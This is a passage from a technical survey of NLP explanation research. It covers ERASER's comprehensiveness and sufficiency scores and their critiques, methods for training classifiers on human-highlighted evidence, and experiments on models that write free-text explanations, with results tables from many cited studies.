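| CoS-E | 0.606 / 0.544 / 0.594 | 0.080 / 0.223 / 0.072 | 0.217 / 0.143 / 0.224 |
| e-SNLI | 0.395 / 0.513 / 0.357 | 0.105 / 0.437 / 0.081 | 0.583 / 0.389 / 0.487 |

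Attention's word rankings matched people's annotations best on five of the seven datasets, but the model's confidence depended more on the words LIME picked out. LIME had the best comprehensiveness and sufficiency on six datasets, and gradients had the best on Evidence Inference. On e-SNLI, attention had worse sufficiency than a random ranking. LIME has an advantage on these two scores because it finds important words by altering the text, which is also how the scores test them.

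On the two long datasets, many results are close to the random baseline. The AUPRC of LIME and gradients is almost the same as a random ranking's, and no method's comprehensiveness is more than 0.05 above random. The clearest exception is sufficiency, where LIME beats the baseline by about 0.10 on Evidence Inference and 0.16 on BoolQ.

Attention's AUPRC also stands out, at 0.506 on Evidence Inference and 0.525 on BoolQ, but it may be an artefact of the calculation. If a model gives nearly all tokens the same score, the precision-recall curve has hardly any points between its two ends. A straight line between the ends gives an area of about (1 + p)/2, where p is the share of tokens marked. This formula gives 0.507 and 0.533 for the two datasets, close to the published values. The sufficiency scores are another reason to doubt the high AUPRC, since the tokens that attention ranked highest were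 no more useful to the model than random ones.

Weak models probably explain much of the rest. BERT reads at most 512 tokens, so DeYoung and colleagues used an older kind of network for the long datasets. That network's F1 for predicting the labels was 0.429 on Evidence Inference and 0.471 on BoolQ, which has only two labels. An explanation method can find little in a model that has barely learned its task, and DeYoung and colleagues also link poor rankings to poor task performance.

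Later studies got higher scores on the same data with BERT. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, report a comprehensiveness of 0.52 for LIME on BoolQ and 0.48 on Evidence Inference. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, report only 0.09 for LIME on BoolQ, against 0.01 for random highlights. The studies removed different amounts of text, so the numbers are not directly comparable. The models probably also read shortened documents, because BERT limits the length of its input. Still, explanations can score clearly above the baseline on these datasets.

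### The objection to deletion

A review with its key words removed, or a bare list of those words, is unlike anything the model saw in training. If the model's confidence falls, it may be because evidence is missing or because the input is unfamiliar. Researchers call this the out-of-distribution problem. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) raised it before ERASER existed.

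Hase and colleagues think the objection needs a better argument. For a given trained model, they say, removing the words is clearly what changed its confidence, because nothing else differs. But training never taught the model how to respond to text with words missing, so its response depends on accidents such as the random numbers it started from. They give the example of a BERT model trained to judge the sentiment of single words. To test an explanation, a researcher replaces the word with a special mask token. The model never saw that token during its sentiment training, so every explanation depends on how the model happens to classify it, while readers expect an explanation to show what the model learned from the data.

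Their remedy is to make altered text familiar to the models by adding a second copy of each example to the training data, with 50% to 95% of its tokens hidden at random. This lowered label accuracy by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets but made the models much more accurate on incomplete text, by up to 22.9 points. It also lowered LIME's comprehensiveness scores, from 0.52 to 0.36 on BoolQ, from 0.48 to 0.34 on Evidence Inference and from 0.82 to 0.75 on SNLI.

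Part of the original scores therefore seems to have come from the input being unusual. It is hard to say how much, because the extra training also teaches a model to use whatever evidence is left, which alone would make deletion less damaging.

Hsia and colleagues showed how easy the problem is to exploit. They trained a detector to recognise whether an input was a normal text, a highlight on its own or a text with its highlight removed. They let the original model answer normal texts as usual, but set the confidence in the predicted label to 1 for a highlight alone and to 0 for a text without its highlight. The predictions and explanations for the original film reviews stayed the same, but attention's comprehensiveness score rose from 0.18 to 0.89. With this trick, even random highlights scored 0.65, well above the 0.38 that LIME scored without it.

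The experiment shows that an explanation can score better without being better, which is a serious weakness in a benchmark that people compete on. It does not show that published scores are wrong, because no ordinary model contains such a detector. DeYoung and colleagues had been cautious, calling their leaderboard a "results board" and describing how to measure faithfulness as an open question.

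### Proposed repairs

One repair is to retrain the model after removing the supposedly important parts of every example, so that incomplete inputs are no longer unfamiliar. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* calls this "remove and retrain". If the new model does much worse, the removed parts probably mattered. The procedure takes a lot of computation, because the researchers repeated the training five times for each explanation method and each amount removed. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) points out that the test also evaluates the retrained model rather than the one people use. If the data contain the same clue twice and only one copy is removed, the new model can learn from the other, which makes a faithful explanation look unfaithful. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that the test is also biased towards blurry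 importance maps.

*F-Fidelity* (2024) uses a lighter form of retraining. It fine-tunes the model before the test so that incomplete inputs differ less from the data it was trained on, but the model being tested is still an altered one.

*Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (Zhao and Aletras, 2023) proposes a way to disturb the text less. It keeps every token in place but randomly sets to zero some of the numbers that represent it. In the soft version of sufficiency, a token with an importance of 0.8 keeps about 80% of its numbers and one with an importance of 0.1 keeps about 10%. This takes account of the whole ranking, whereas deletion treats every token above the cut-off alike. Zhao and Aletras found that the soft scores consistently favoured more faithful explanations than the original scores did.

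Neither approach solves the problem that raw scores are hard to interpret. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) found that when comments contained no personal attack, annotators had marked few or no words in them. These nearly empty highlights still appeared highly sufficient, because the model gave much the same answer when it received no text at all.

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, correct for this by measuring how much of the model's confidence the highlight preserves beyond what an empty input would produce:

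retention = [m(r) − m(empty)] / [m(x) − m(empty)]

In the earlier example, the model's confidence was 0.90 on the full review and 0.85 on the highlight, so sufficiency is 0.05 regardless of its confidence with no text. If its confidence with no text is 0.50, the highlight preserves 0.35/0.40, or 88%, of the increase from reading the full review. If it is 0.80, the highlight preserves only 0.05/0.10, or 50%.

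Comparing different models is even harder. *Normalized AOPC* (2024) shows that the highest and lowest possible averages depend on how a model works internally, so two models' scores may differ for reasons unrelated to their explanations. It proposes rescaling each score between these two limits, which takes a lot of computation.

Basu and Chakraborty also compare each highlight with 50 random ones of the same size. A highlight's win rate is the share of these it beats. In 18 of their 56 English-language tests with deletion, the explanations did worse than random choices. In ERASER, DeYoung and colleagues reported random baselines for their token rankings, but no statistical test of the difference. Basu and Chakraborty's criticism that ERASER doesn't show whether an explanation beats random tokens is therefore slightly unfair.

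Scores also depend on how words are removed. Basu and Chakraborty tested seven language models by deleting the unmarked words and by replacing them with words from other examples. For Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, the attention-based highlights had a win rate of 86.4% with deletion and 42.6% with replacement. For Qwen on the same data, both rates were about 77%. On long film reviews, replacement usually gave the higher score, perhaps because deleting most of a long review leaves a badly damaged text. Llama 3.2 scored 71.3% with deletion and 91.8% with replacement. High scores under both methods are much better evidence than a high score under one.

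### Use in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use both faithfulness scores, often in modified form. *Noiser* (2025) describes them as widely used but uses the soft versions to evaluate its own method for explaining language models. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) adapts the soft versions further for models that generate text one token at a time.

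In *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026) kept the original deletion method and ERASER's averaging formula, with cut-offs from 10% to 50%. They removed up to 16 attention layers from each of five language models to reduce the computation needed to run them. Accuracy often stayed high, but the faithfulness scores of LIME and a similar method often got worse or fluctuated. But removing layers produces a different model, so the warning in *Normalized AOPC* applies to these comparisons.

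*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) studies how to find which input sentences led a model to write a particular sentence. The researchers prompt the model again with only the selected sentences, or with the rest of the input, and an NLI model judges whether the new output entails the original sentence. Removing the selected sentences has a limited effect, because a language model can often produce plausible text from memory.

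In *Agentic LLM Reasoning in Pediatric Diabetes Outcome Prediction from Multimodal Medical Records*, Palacios, Qi and colleagues (2026) applied ERASER's scores to a system that predicts complications in children with diabetes and cites the values in the medical record that support each prediction. Sufficiency was 0.95, on a scale where higher is better, while comprehensiveness was only 0.08 for type 2 diabetes and 0.05 for type 1. The cited values were enough to reproduce the prediction, but no single one was decisive. Masking the ten most important citations together changed the prediction by 0.32 on average, about five times as much as masking ten random values. Without this test on groups of values, the low comprehensiveness could have been mistaken for evidence that the predictions didn't depend on the cited values.

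The objection to unfamiliar text also persists. The definition of faithfulness in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) requires an explanation to predict what happens when someone alters the input, but only for kinds of alteration that the model met in training.

ERASER's distinction between plausibility and faithfulness has held up better than its formulas. Basu and Chakraborty checked whether explanations that resembled the human highlights in e-SNLI also had higher win rates. They tested three language models on about 400 examples each and found no correlation, although samples of that size could miss a weak one.

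## Training a classifier on highlighted words

Researchers were training classifiers on highlighted words long before ERASER. The earliest method trains a classifier to be less confident when the highlighted words are deleted. Later methods penalise a model for relying on words that aren't highlighted, or train it to select the highlighted words itself.

### Reviews with the evidence deleted

*Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization* (Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko, 2007) is based on film reviews from the Internet Movie Database. One of the researchers read 1,800 reviews and highlighted the passages that would persuade someone to see the film or avoid it, an average of 8.55 per review. The team then made several copies of each review and deleted a different highlighted passage from each copy.

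Their classifier was a support vector machine, which gives every word in the vocabulary a weight and adds up the weights of the words in a review. A total above zero means "positive". If x is the review, w the weights and y the correct label (+1 or −1), ordinary training requires:

y · (w · x) ≥ 1 − ξ

The slack ξ measures how far a review falls short of the target. For every copy v, Zaidan and colleagues added a second requirement:

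y · (w · x − w · v) ≥ μ · (1 − ξ′)

The original must beat the copy by a margin μ, again with some slack. Training looks for the weights that minimise:

½‖w‖² + C · Σξ + C_contrast · Σξ′

The first term keeps the weights small, and the two constants set how heavily each kind of slack is penalized. Suppose μ is 0.5 and a positive review scores 1.2. If deleting "the romance was enchanting" lowers the score only to 1.0, the difference is 0.2 and the slack is 0.6. Raising the weights of words such as "enchanting" reduces that slack with the smallest increase in the rest of the objective.

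Words that appear in both the original and the copy cancel out, so the new requirement directly affects only the highlighted words. This suited the data, because annotators were told they did not need to mark everything.

With 1,600 training reviews, the highlights raised accuracy from 88.5% to 92.2%, which removed about a third of the errors. The test set had only 200 reviews, but the researchers averaged over nine overlapping training sets and the difference was statistically significant. Highlighting only half of the training reviews still gave 91.7%. Training on the highlighted passages alone did worse than ordinary training, and even worse than training on reviews with those passages removed, so the unmarked text also contained useful evidence.

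Deleting highlighted words is harder with other kinds of model. This classifier only recorded which words were present, so it didn't matter that deletion broke the grammar. For models that use grammar, Zaidan and colleagues suggested replacing the words with a placeholder. They saw no good equivalent for images. If an annotator highlights the crossing that distinguishes an 8 from a 0, painting over those pixels creates new shapes that the model may react to.

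*Rationale-Augmented Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification* (2016) applies the idea to neural networks. The highlights are whole sentences that directly support a document's label, and the network learns to recognise them.

### Penalising the gradient

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, changed the loss and left the training examples as they were. Their annotations mark the parts of the input that should not matter. For a highlighted text, these would be the unmarked words. The loss for one example is:

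L = L_label + λ₁ · Σ_d (A_d · g_d)² + λ₂ · Σθ²

A_d is 1 if input d should be irrelevant and 0 otherwise. The gradient g_d measures how much the sum of the model's log probabilities over the classes changes when that input changes slightly. The loss therefore penalizes a model for reacting to an input that should be irrelevant, even if the model predicts the correct label. The last term keeps the model's parameters θ small.

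Ross and colleagues chose not to require large gradients on the relevant inputs, because nobody knows in advance how large they should be, and for a confident prediction they should often be small.

They tested the penalty on handwritten digits with a grey square in one corner. The shade of the square indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. A network trained without the penalty scored 99.6% in training but 55% in testing. When the researchers penalised gradients on the squares, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the same as the network achieved on digits without squares.

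A second test combined measurements of flowers with measurements of breast tumours, so that either set was enough to predict the label. An ordinary network's accuracy fell from 92% to 81% when the flower measurements were missing from the test data. A network penalised for relying on those measurements was almost equally accurate with or without them.

These results are strong, but the researchers had planted the shortcuts themselves and knew exactly which inputs the model should ignore. A person highlighting a film review cannot be so precise. The researchers' only text dataset was the collection of Christian and atheist documents described earlier, and the penalties for it came from a previous model's gradients, not from human highlights.

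The strength of the penalty is also hard to set. Accuracy on validation data is a poor guide because those data usually contain the same shortcut. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the label term and the penalty are about the same size. If the penalty is far too strong, the network doesn't learn from the labels and does no better than guessing.

Using gradients has two other weaknesses. A gradient can be close to zero when the model is confident, even for an input that matters to the prediction. Gradients are also calculated for individual inputs, which may mean nothing to an annotator. A language model represents each word as a long list of numbers, and an annotator can't say which of those numbers should be irrelevant.

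### Supervising attention

Attention avoids the last problem because each weight belongs to a token. Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, trained BERT on HateXplain, a set of 20,148 social media posts labelled normal, offensive or hateful. They used this loss:

L_total = L_label + α · (1/n) · Σ (a_i − r_i)²

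Here a_i is the share of attention that token i receives, r_i is 1 if annotators highlighted it and 0 if not, and n is the number of tokens. The second term applies only to offensive or hateful posts with highlights. The attention comes from one of BERT's attention heads, each of which computes its own set of weights.

The attention shares add up to 1, but the highlight values usually add up to more. If annotators marked four tokens, the second term is smallest when the model gives each of them 0.25 and the rest nothing, though even then it is not zero. The term therefore treats all marked tokens as equally important and all unmarked ones as useless.

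| Measure on HateXplain | Ordinary BERT | With attention supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.690 | 0.696 |
| Overlap with human highlights (IoU F1) | 0.130 | 0.539 |
| Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 0.447 | 0.417 |
| Sufficiency (lower is better) | 0.057 | −0.013 |

Overlap with the human highlights quadrupled, while accuracy rose by less than its standard deviation across runs (0.007). The two faithfulness scores moved in opposite directions. For comparison, Eilertsen and colleagues include an earlier way of supervising BERT's attention on the same data, which did not improve the overlap (0.120) and had an accuracy of 0.698.

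The researchers also varied α from 0 to 100. Overlap rose from 0.019 to 0.572, while classification performance stayed about the same, so the labels probably do not depend much on this head's attention. The loss constrains only this head, and the others can still attend to any word in the post.

One example is a post that compares refugees to rabid foxes. The supervised model focused on the comparison, as the annotators had, and its probability for the correct label, hate speech, rose from 7% to 39%. It still predicted "offensive", with a probability of 60%.

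Better agreement with people may be valuable in itself. *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?* (2019) reports that human judges preferred explanations from supervised attention to those from ordinary attention.

### Selecting the evidence first

The extractor and predictor design goes further than attention because the predictor never receives the unselected words. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, introduced a version that needs no human highlights. The extractor gives each word a value z of 1 (keep) or 0 (drop), and the predictor estimates a rating ŷ from the words that remain. The loss is:

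L = ‖ŷ − y‖² + λ₁ · Σ z_t + λ₂ · Σ |z_t − z_(t−1)|

The first term is the error in the rating. The second is a sparsity penalty, which adds λ₁ for every selected word, and the third adds λ₂ for every switch between keeping and dropping words. Three neighbouring words in the middle of a text add 3λ₁ + 2λ₂ to the loss, while three scattered ones add 3λ₁ + 6λ₂, so training encourages the model to select phrases.

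Such a model is difficult to train because the gradient of a hard choice is zero almost everywhere, as Wu (2022) explains in *Learning with Latent Structures in Natural Language Processing*. A tiny change in the extractor's scores usually leaves the selection unchanged, so the gradient doesn't indicate how to adjust them. Lei and colleagues addressed this by sampling several selections and making those with lower loss more likely. A later alternative, the Gumbel-softmax, replaces the hard 0s and 1s with values in between, so that gradients can pass through.

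Lei and colleagues tested the model on beer reviews with separate ratings for appearance, smell and palate. When it selected 14% of the words to predict the appearance rating, 96.3% of the selected words came from sentences about appearance. The figure was 80.6% for an attention model that selected 13% of the words. The measure is lenient, since any word from the right sentence counts. The researchers also had to train on reviews whose ratings for different aspects were less correlated than usual, because strong correlations could confuse the model.

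The design has a serious failure mode called collapse, in which the extractor selects everything or nothing. Human highlights offer a way to prevent it. The extractor's choice for each token can be compared with the annotator's:

L = L_label + (λ/n) · Σ L_token(r_i, r̂_i)

L_token is the error in the extractor's prediction r̂_i of whether the annotator marked token i. In 2020, DeYoung and colleagues compared models trained with and without this token-level supervision on all seven ERASER datasets.

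| Dataset | Label score without → with highlights | Overlap (IoU F1) without → with highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | 0.461 → 0.461 | 0.000 → 0.000 |
| BoolQ | 0.380 → 0.381 | 0.000 → 0.000 |
| Movie Reviews | 0.920 → 0.914 | 0.012 → 0.124 |
| FEVER | 0.718 → 0.719 | 0.000 → 0.218 |
| MultiRC | 0.648 → 0.655 | 0.000 → 0.271 |
| CoS-E | 0.476 → 0.477 | 0.000 → 0.255 |
| e-SNLI | 0.903 → 0.917 | 0.261 → 0.693 |

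Supervision improved the overlap on five datasets, including three where the unsupervised model had scored zero. The label scores hardly changed, with only e-SNLI's moving by more than a point. DeYoung and colleagues do not report how much these scores vary between runs. They concluded that agreement with people did not seem strongly correlated with predictive performance.

*Why do you think that?* (Glockner, Habernal and Gurevych, 2020) reports more benefit with a model that selects whole sentences. The model predicts the label from each sentence separately and learns to select the sentences that predict it best. In the single-sentence version, highlight supervision raised accuracy from 90.1% to 90.7% on FEVER and from 66.8% to 69.1% on MultiRC. Ordinary BERT scored 90.2% and 67.7%. These gains are within the variation between training runs.

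On film reviews, supervision raised the model's accuracy from 60.6% to 85.8%, but ordinary BERT reached 90.1%. Glockner and colleagues think the method is unsuited to reviews, which often contain evidence for both labels.

### Why imitating the annotator is not enough

Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021), in *What to Learn, and How*, tried to find out why highlights help so little. They write that earlier methods, including those of Zaidan and Ross, had generally failed to improve accuracy significantly. Zaidan and colleagues did get a significant gain, but the claim is true of most of the work with neural networks.

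They first checked whether the highlights contain information a model can use. They trained a BERT model on full texts and then tested it on the human highlights alone, which raised its accuracy on MultiRC from 68.1% to 73.9%. In one example, a story says that Susan called all of her friends and that she has five. The question is how many people she called, and the proposed answer is five. A model that selected its own evidence wrongly rejected this answer, but accepted it when given only the human highlight.

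On FEVER, accuracy barely changed, from 90.2% with the full text to 89.4% with the highlights. On e-SNLI, it fell from 89.7% to 73.9%. When the researchers also trained BERT on highlighted text, it scored nearly 100% on e-SNLI, but they attribute this to label leakage from the collection rules.

Carton and colleagues then removed tokens from the highlights or added irrelevant ones to see how accurate an extractor would have to be. On MultiRC, the classifier did better with the highlights than with the full text until about 40% of the highlighted tokens were missing. Adding the same number of irrelevant tokens did much less harm, so an extractor should select too much rather than too little. On FEVER and e-SNLI, an extractor would have to find more than 90% of the highlighted tokens to be of any use.

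Some highlights were also harmful. BERT answered 26% of the MultiRC questions wrongly from the highlights, but it answered 27% of those missed questions correctly from the full text. Together with the overall accuracies, this implies that using the highlights instead of the full text corrected about 13 answers in every 100 and spoiled about 7.

These tests show what a model could gain from nearly perfect highlights, but a trained extractor has to find the evidence itself. On MultiRC, the standard version found 52.9% of the highlighted tokens, less than the about 60% that the damage test suggests it needed.

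| Model | MultiRC | FEVER | e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 68.1% | 90.2% | 89.7% |
| Extractor and predictor, no highlights | 67.2% | 88.3% | 88.9% |
| Extractor and predictor, plain highlight supervision | 67.0% | 90.7% | 87.8% |
| Best modified version | 71.2% | 91.5% | 90.1% |

Plain highlight supervision did worse than ordinary BERT on MultiRC and e-SNLI, but part of the drop came from splitting the model in two. On MultiRC, the split lowered accuracy by 0.9 points and supervision lowered it by only another 0.2. On e-SNLI, the split lowered it by 0.8 points and supervision by another 1.1. On FEVER, supervision more than made up for the loss from splitting. DeYoung and colleagues, however, found that supervision improved their model on e-SNLI, so the effect seems to depend on details of the training.

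### Four changes to the supervision

The per-token loss treats a missed piece of evidence and an unnecessary word as equally bad, and it treats all highlights as equally useful. Carton and colleagues made four changes to address this:

- They counted errors on highlighted tokens up to five times as heavily as errors on other tokens, so that the extractor would miss less.
- They averaged the extractor's scores over each sentence and kept or dropped whole sentences. They did not apply this to e-SNLI, where people had marked single words.
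- They let the predictor see the full text, with a learned tag on each token to show whether the extractor considered it important.
- They ignored a highlight during training if the predictor could not get the correct label from it.

They trained models with 72 combinations of settings on MultiRC, 72 on FEVER and 36 on e-SNLI. The best MultiRC model used the first three changes. It found 78.4% of the highlighted tokens, up from 52.9%, and was 3.1 points more accurate than ordinary BERT. The best FEVER model used sentences and tags, and the best e-SNLI model used tags and heavier weights. The gains over ordinary BERT were statistically significant on MultiRC and FEVER, but the 0.4-point gain on e-SNLI was not.

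The gains may be somewhat inflated, because the best modified version was the best of dozens of runs, while the plain supervised model was the best of three. The significance test accounts for chance in the test questions but not for variation between training runs. Glockner and colleagues found that ordinary BERT's accuracy on MultiRC had a standard deviation of 1.6 points over three runs. A real improvement on MultiRC is still likely, because three of the four changes had a significant positive effect there when the researchers analysed all the runs together. Heavier weights added about 1.7 points on average, whole sentences 1.5 and tags 1.2.

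The e-SNLI result looks even weaker under the same analysis. Although the best model used tags, they lowered accuracy by about a point on average.

Another drawback of tags is that the predictor can read the whole text, so nobody can be sure that it relied on the selected words. That assurance is the main advantage of the extractor and predictor design, but the most accurate model on every dataset used tags and therefore lacked it.

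Ignoring unhelpful highlights had no significant effect on accuracy on MultiRC and lowered it on FEVER and e-SNLI, by about 3.2 points on e-SNLI. This was meant to make the extractor better at finding useful evidence by keeping it from learning from poor examples. But its agreement with the helpful highlights also fell, from an F1 of 79.0 to 61.2 on FEVER and from 61.2 to 49.0 on e-SNLI. Carton and colleagues suggest that the extractor had less data to learn from. A highlight that misleads the predictor can still be a good example of what annotators mark, so discarding it may remove useful training data.

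A model can also find the right evidence but predict the wrong label. One FEVER claim is that the film company Legendary Entertainment is a subsidiary of Warner Bros. The human highlight left out the sentence stating that Legendary belongs to the Wanda Group. The best model selected that sentence but still classified the claim as supported.

In all three datasets, the model has to check a statement against a text. Carton and colleagues point out that opinions in a review are often scattered and repeated, so their findings may not apply to sentiment analysis.

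### Newer models

In *Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection with Moral Rationales*, Vargas, Trager and colleagues (2026) applied the attention loss of Eilertsen and colleagues to 7,000 Brazilian Instagram comments. The highlights in this dataset mark words that express a moral judgement, such as an accusation of cheating or disloyalty. For hate speech detection, accuracy rose by 0.0004, which is less than one comment in a test set of about 700. Macro F1, which gives each label equal weight, rose by 0.0082, and overlap with the human highlights rose by 0.0743. Comprehensiveness fell by 0.0203.

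*Less Is Moral* (2026) combines a selector with attention to detect moral values in text. The selector first learns from human highlights, using a per-token loss and a penalty on abrupt changes between neighbouring tokens, similar to the penalty Lei and colleagues used. Its output then adjusts how much each token contributes to the representation of the whole text. Unmarked words can still contribute, as in the tagged version by Carton and colleagues.

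In the two hate speech studies, as in work from before 2025, training on highlights made models' explanations look more like people's and had little effect on accuracy. But both studies trained models of the BERT family, which dates from 2018. Vargas and colleagues also tested GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B, but only by prompting them, so it remains unclear whether a large language model would gain more from being trained on highlights.

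*Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* (2025) compared several ways of training larger language models on written explanations and found that only one consistently beat training on labels alone.

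## Training a model to write explanations

Written explanations can improve a model's answers in two ways. Learning to write them may change how the model processes its input, and reading one before answering gives it extra evidence. Researchers tried both with pretrained language models soon after e-SNLI appeared, and their results seemed to conflict.

### One model writes, another reads

*Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning* (Rajani, McCann and colleagues, 2019) introduced CoS-E, a collection of explanations for CommonsenseQA, which is a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life. Crowd workers saw each question with its correct answer, highlighted the relevant words and wrote a short explanation. One question asks what people are trying to do when they eat a hamburger with friends, and the choices are "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion". The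 worker wrote that a hamburger with friends usually indicates a good time.

Rajani and colleagues then divided the task between two models. They fine-tuned GPT, an early language model from OpenAI, to write an explanation from the question and the choices, without the answer. BERT received the question, GPT's explanation and each choice in turn, and picked the choice with the highest score. The second network in Camburu and colleagues' explain-first models, by contrast, received only the explanation.

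The researchers also trained BERT with human-written explanations and tested it without any. To find an upper limit on its performance, they gave it human-written explanations during testing too.

| Explanations that BERT received | Three choices (validation) | Five choices (test) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.8% | 56.7% |
| Human-written, in training only | 65.5% | 58.2% |
| Model-written, in training and testing | 72.6% | 55.7% |
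| Human-written, in training and testing | 89.8% | – |

On questions with three answer choices, GPT's explanations raised BERT's accuracy by 8.8 points. The paper's headline gain of 10 points is the two-model system's lead over GPT answering alone. The organisers of CommonsenseQA later released a harder version with five choices, on which the same method scored a point lower than BERT without explanations. GPT's explanations often contained the right answer, but BERT failed to use it. For a question about where to store spare linens near your socks, GPT wrote that a dresser drawer is the only place for linens, but BERT did not choose "dresser drawers".

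No real system could reach 89.8%, because the workers knew the answers and 58% of their explanations contain them. With the human-written explanations, BERT scored 84.5% even without seeing the questions. When Rajani and colleagues replaced 50 explanations with misleading ones, BERT's accuracy on those questions fell from 60% to 30%. An explanation therefore helps a model like BERT only if the writer already has a good idea of the answer.

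In the second row of the table, human-written explanations served only as a training signal, and the gains were 1.7 and 1.5 points. On the 950 validation questions, 1.7 points is about 16 questions, which could easily be chance.

### One model does both

Narang, Roberts and colleagues (2020), in *WT5?!*, used a single model called T5, which treats every task as turning one text into another. They put the word "explain" in front of the input and trained T5 to write the label followed by an explanation. For a review that complains about the acting, the target was "negative explanation: the acting was terrible". This needed no second network and no weight α to balance two losses, because the ordinary training loss covers every token of the output. The model's probability for the whole output is:

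p(label, explanation | input) = p(label | input) · p(explanation | input, label)

The model chooses the label before it writes the explanation, so the explanation cannot change the label at test time. Any gain in accuracy has to come from how training on explanations changed the model's parameters.

The table gives results for the largest version, with 11 billion parameters. For the last two columns, five people judged whether each of 100 explanations supported its label. On Movie Reviews and MultiRC, the explanations are highlights that the model copied out as text.

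| Dataset | Label score | Best earlier score | Model's explanations judged good | Human explanations judged good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 92.3 | 91.6 | 90% | 78% |
| CoS-E (five choices) | 82.7 | 83.7 | 30% | 16% |
| Movie Reviews | 99.0 | 92.2 | 94% | 99% |
| MultiRC | 86.6 | 87.6 | 50% | 51% |

Only the MultiRC row compares T5 with and without explanations, and T5 scored a point lower with them. The other earlier scores came from different models, so they are weak evidence about the effect of explanations.

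In a more informative experiment, Narang and colleagues kept all the labels but removed most of the human-written explanations from the training data, leaving as few as 100. Accuracy on e-SNLI and CoS-E stayed about the same, though it should have fallen if the explanations had been improving the model's predicted labels. On CoS-E, the model's explanations also stayed as good as before, so it needed very few examples to learn what an explanation looks like. Learning to produce highlights took many more examples. On MultiRC, the overlap with human highlights fell to zero when fewer than 10,000 annotated examples remained.

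The 16% for CoS-E suggests problems with the data. One worker explained the answer "cooties" as "american horror comedy film directed". A model can learn little about common sense from such text.

### Reconciling CoS-E and WT5

The two studies used different setups, so their results on whether explanations help with common-sense questions conflict less than they appear to. The large gain on CoS-E came from reading model-written explanations at test time, which WT5 never does. It also occurred only with three answer choices, while WT5 used the five-choice version. The closest comparison to WT5 is BERT trained with human-written explanations but tested without them, which improved only slightly.

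Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020) compared the two designs in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, using T5-Base and the same data for both. Using human-written explanations, they trained one copy of the model to write explanations from the input and other copies to predict the label from an explanation, with or without the input. The first and third rows below are calculated by subtraction from the accuracies and differences they report.

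| What the labelling model reads at test time | e-SNLI | CoS-E, three choices | CoS-E, five choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input only | 90.95% | 69.16% | 61.75% |
| Model-written explanation only | 89.11% | 53.47% | 45.45% |
| Input and model-written explanation | 89.32% | 57.05% | 48.98% |
| Input and human-written explanation | 98.72% | 90.42% | 80.84% |

Model-written explanations lowered accuracy on all three datasets, by 12 to 16 points on CoS-E. Wiegreffe and colleagues argue that a model can hardly justify an answer it has not chosen, so it has to guess the answer while writing, without having been trained on answers. In their tests, a single model that produced both label and explanation had half as many parameters as the pair of models that explained first and then answered, but was more accurate. Its explanations also made the correct label easier to recover.

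Differences in training may explain why these losses occurred even though BERT gained 8.8 points on the three-choice questions. The T5 reader learned from explanations by people who knew the answer, so relying on them would have helped during training. It then received text from a model that was often wrong. BERT trained on GPT's explanations and could learn how far to rely on them. GPT may also have contributed knowledge that BERT lacked. Rajani and colleagues did not test a simple combination of the two models' answers, which could have shown whether the explanations themselves mattered.

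The single-model design seems to have little effect on accuracy. The T5-Base version of WT5 scored 90.9% on e-SNLI and 59.4% on the five-choice questions in CoS-E, while T5-Base trained on labels alone scored 90.95% and 61.75%. The two models' scores come from separate studies, so the two-point gap on CoS-E may reflect other differences in training.

### From human writers to larger models

In all these experiments, models learned to explain from explanations written by people, even where a second model was later given machine-written ones. Since then, larger language models have come to do much of the writing. *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes model-written explanations as close to a default when developers fine-tune smaller models.

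The purpose of the text has changed as well. An e-SNLI worker knew the label and justified it. A larger model usually writes a chain of thought, which is a series of reasoning steps that ends in an answer. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, notes that researchers introduced chains of thought mainly to improve performance. The order is the reverse of WT5's:

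p(explanation, answer | input) = p(explanation | input) · p(answer | input, explanation)

Here the explanation can improve or worsen the answer. A gain from this training also has more than one possible cause, because the smaller model may be learning the larger model's knowledge.

Dhaini, Vladika and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM-Generated Textual Explanations Enhance Model Classification Performance?*, compared human-written and model-written explanations. They used 840 e-SNLI pairs and the 750 health claims of HealthFC, whose explanations summarise medical evidence, and had four language models write alternative explanations. They then fine-tuned four BERT-type classifiers with explanations in both the training and the test data, and also gave explanations to three large language models without fine-tuning them.

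The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with no explanations. The ranges cover the different models and prompts that produced the explanations.

| Classifier and dataset | Human-written | Model-written |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned classifiers, e-SNLI | +29 | +8 to +19 |
| Fine-tuned classifiers, HealthFC | +3 | +4 to +7 |
| Large language models, e-SNLI | +15 | −16 to −7 |
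| Large language models, HealthFC | −9 | −8 to +5 |

Human-written explanations were clearly better than model-written ones on e-SNLI, but part of their advantage is probably label leakage, since Dhaini and colleagues told the models not to reveal or hint at the label. On HealthFC, the model-written explanations were slightly better for the fine-tuned classifiers, though the differences were smaller than the variation between classifiers.

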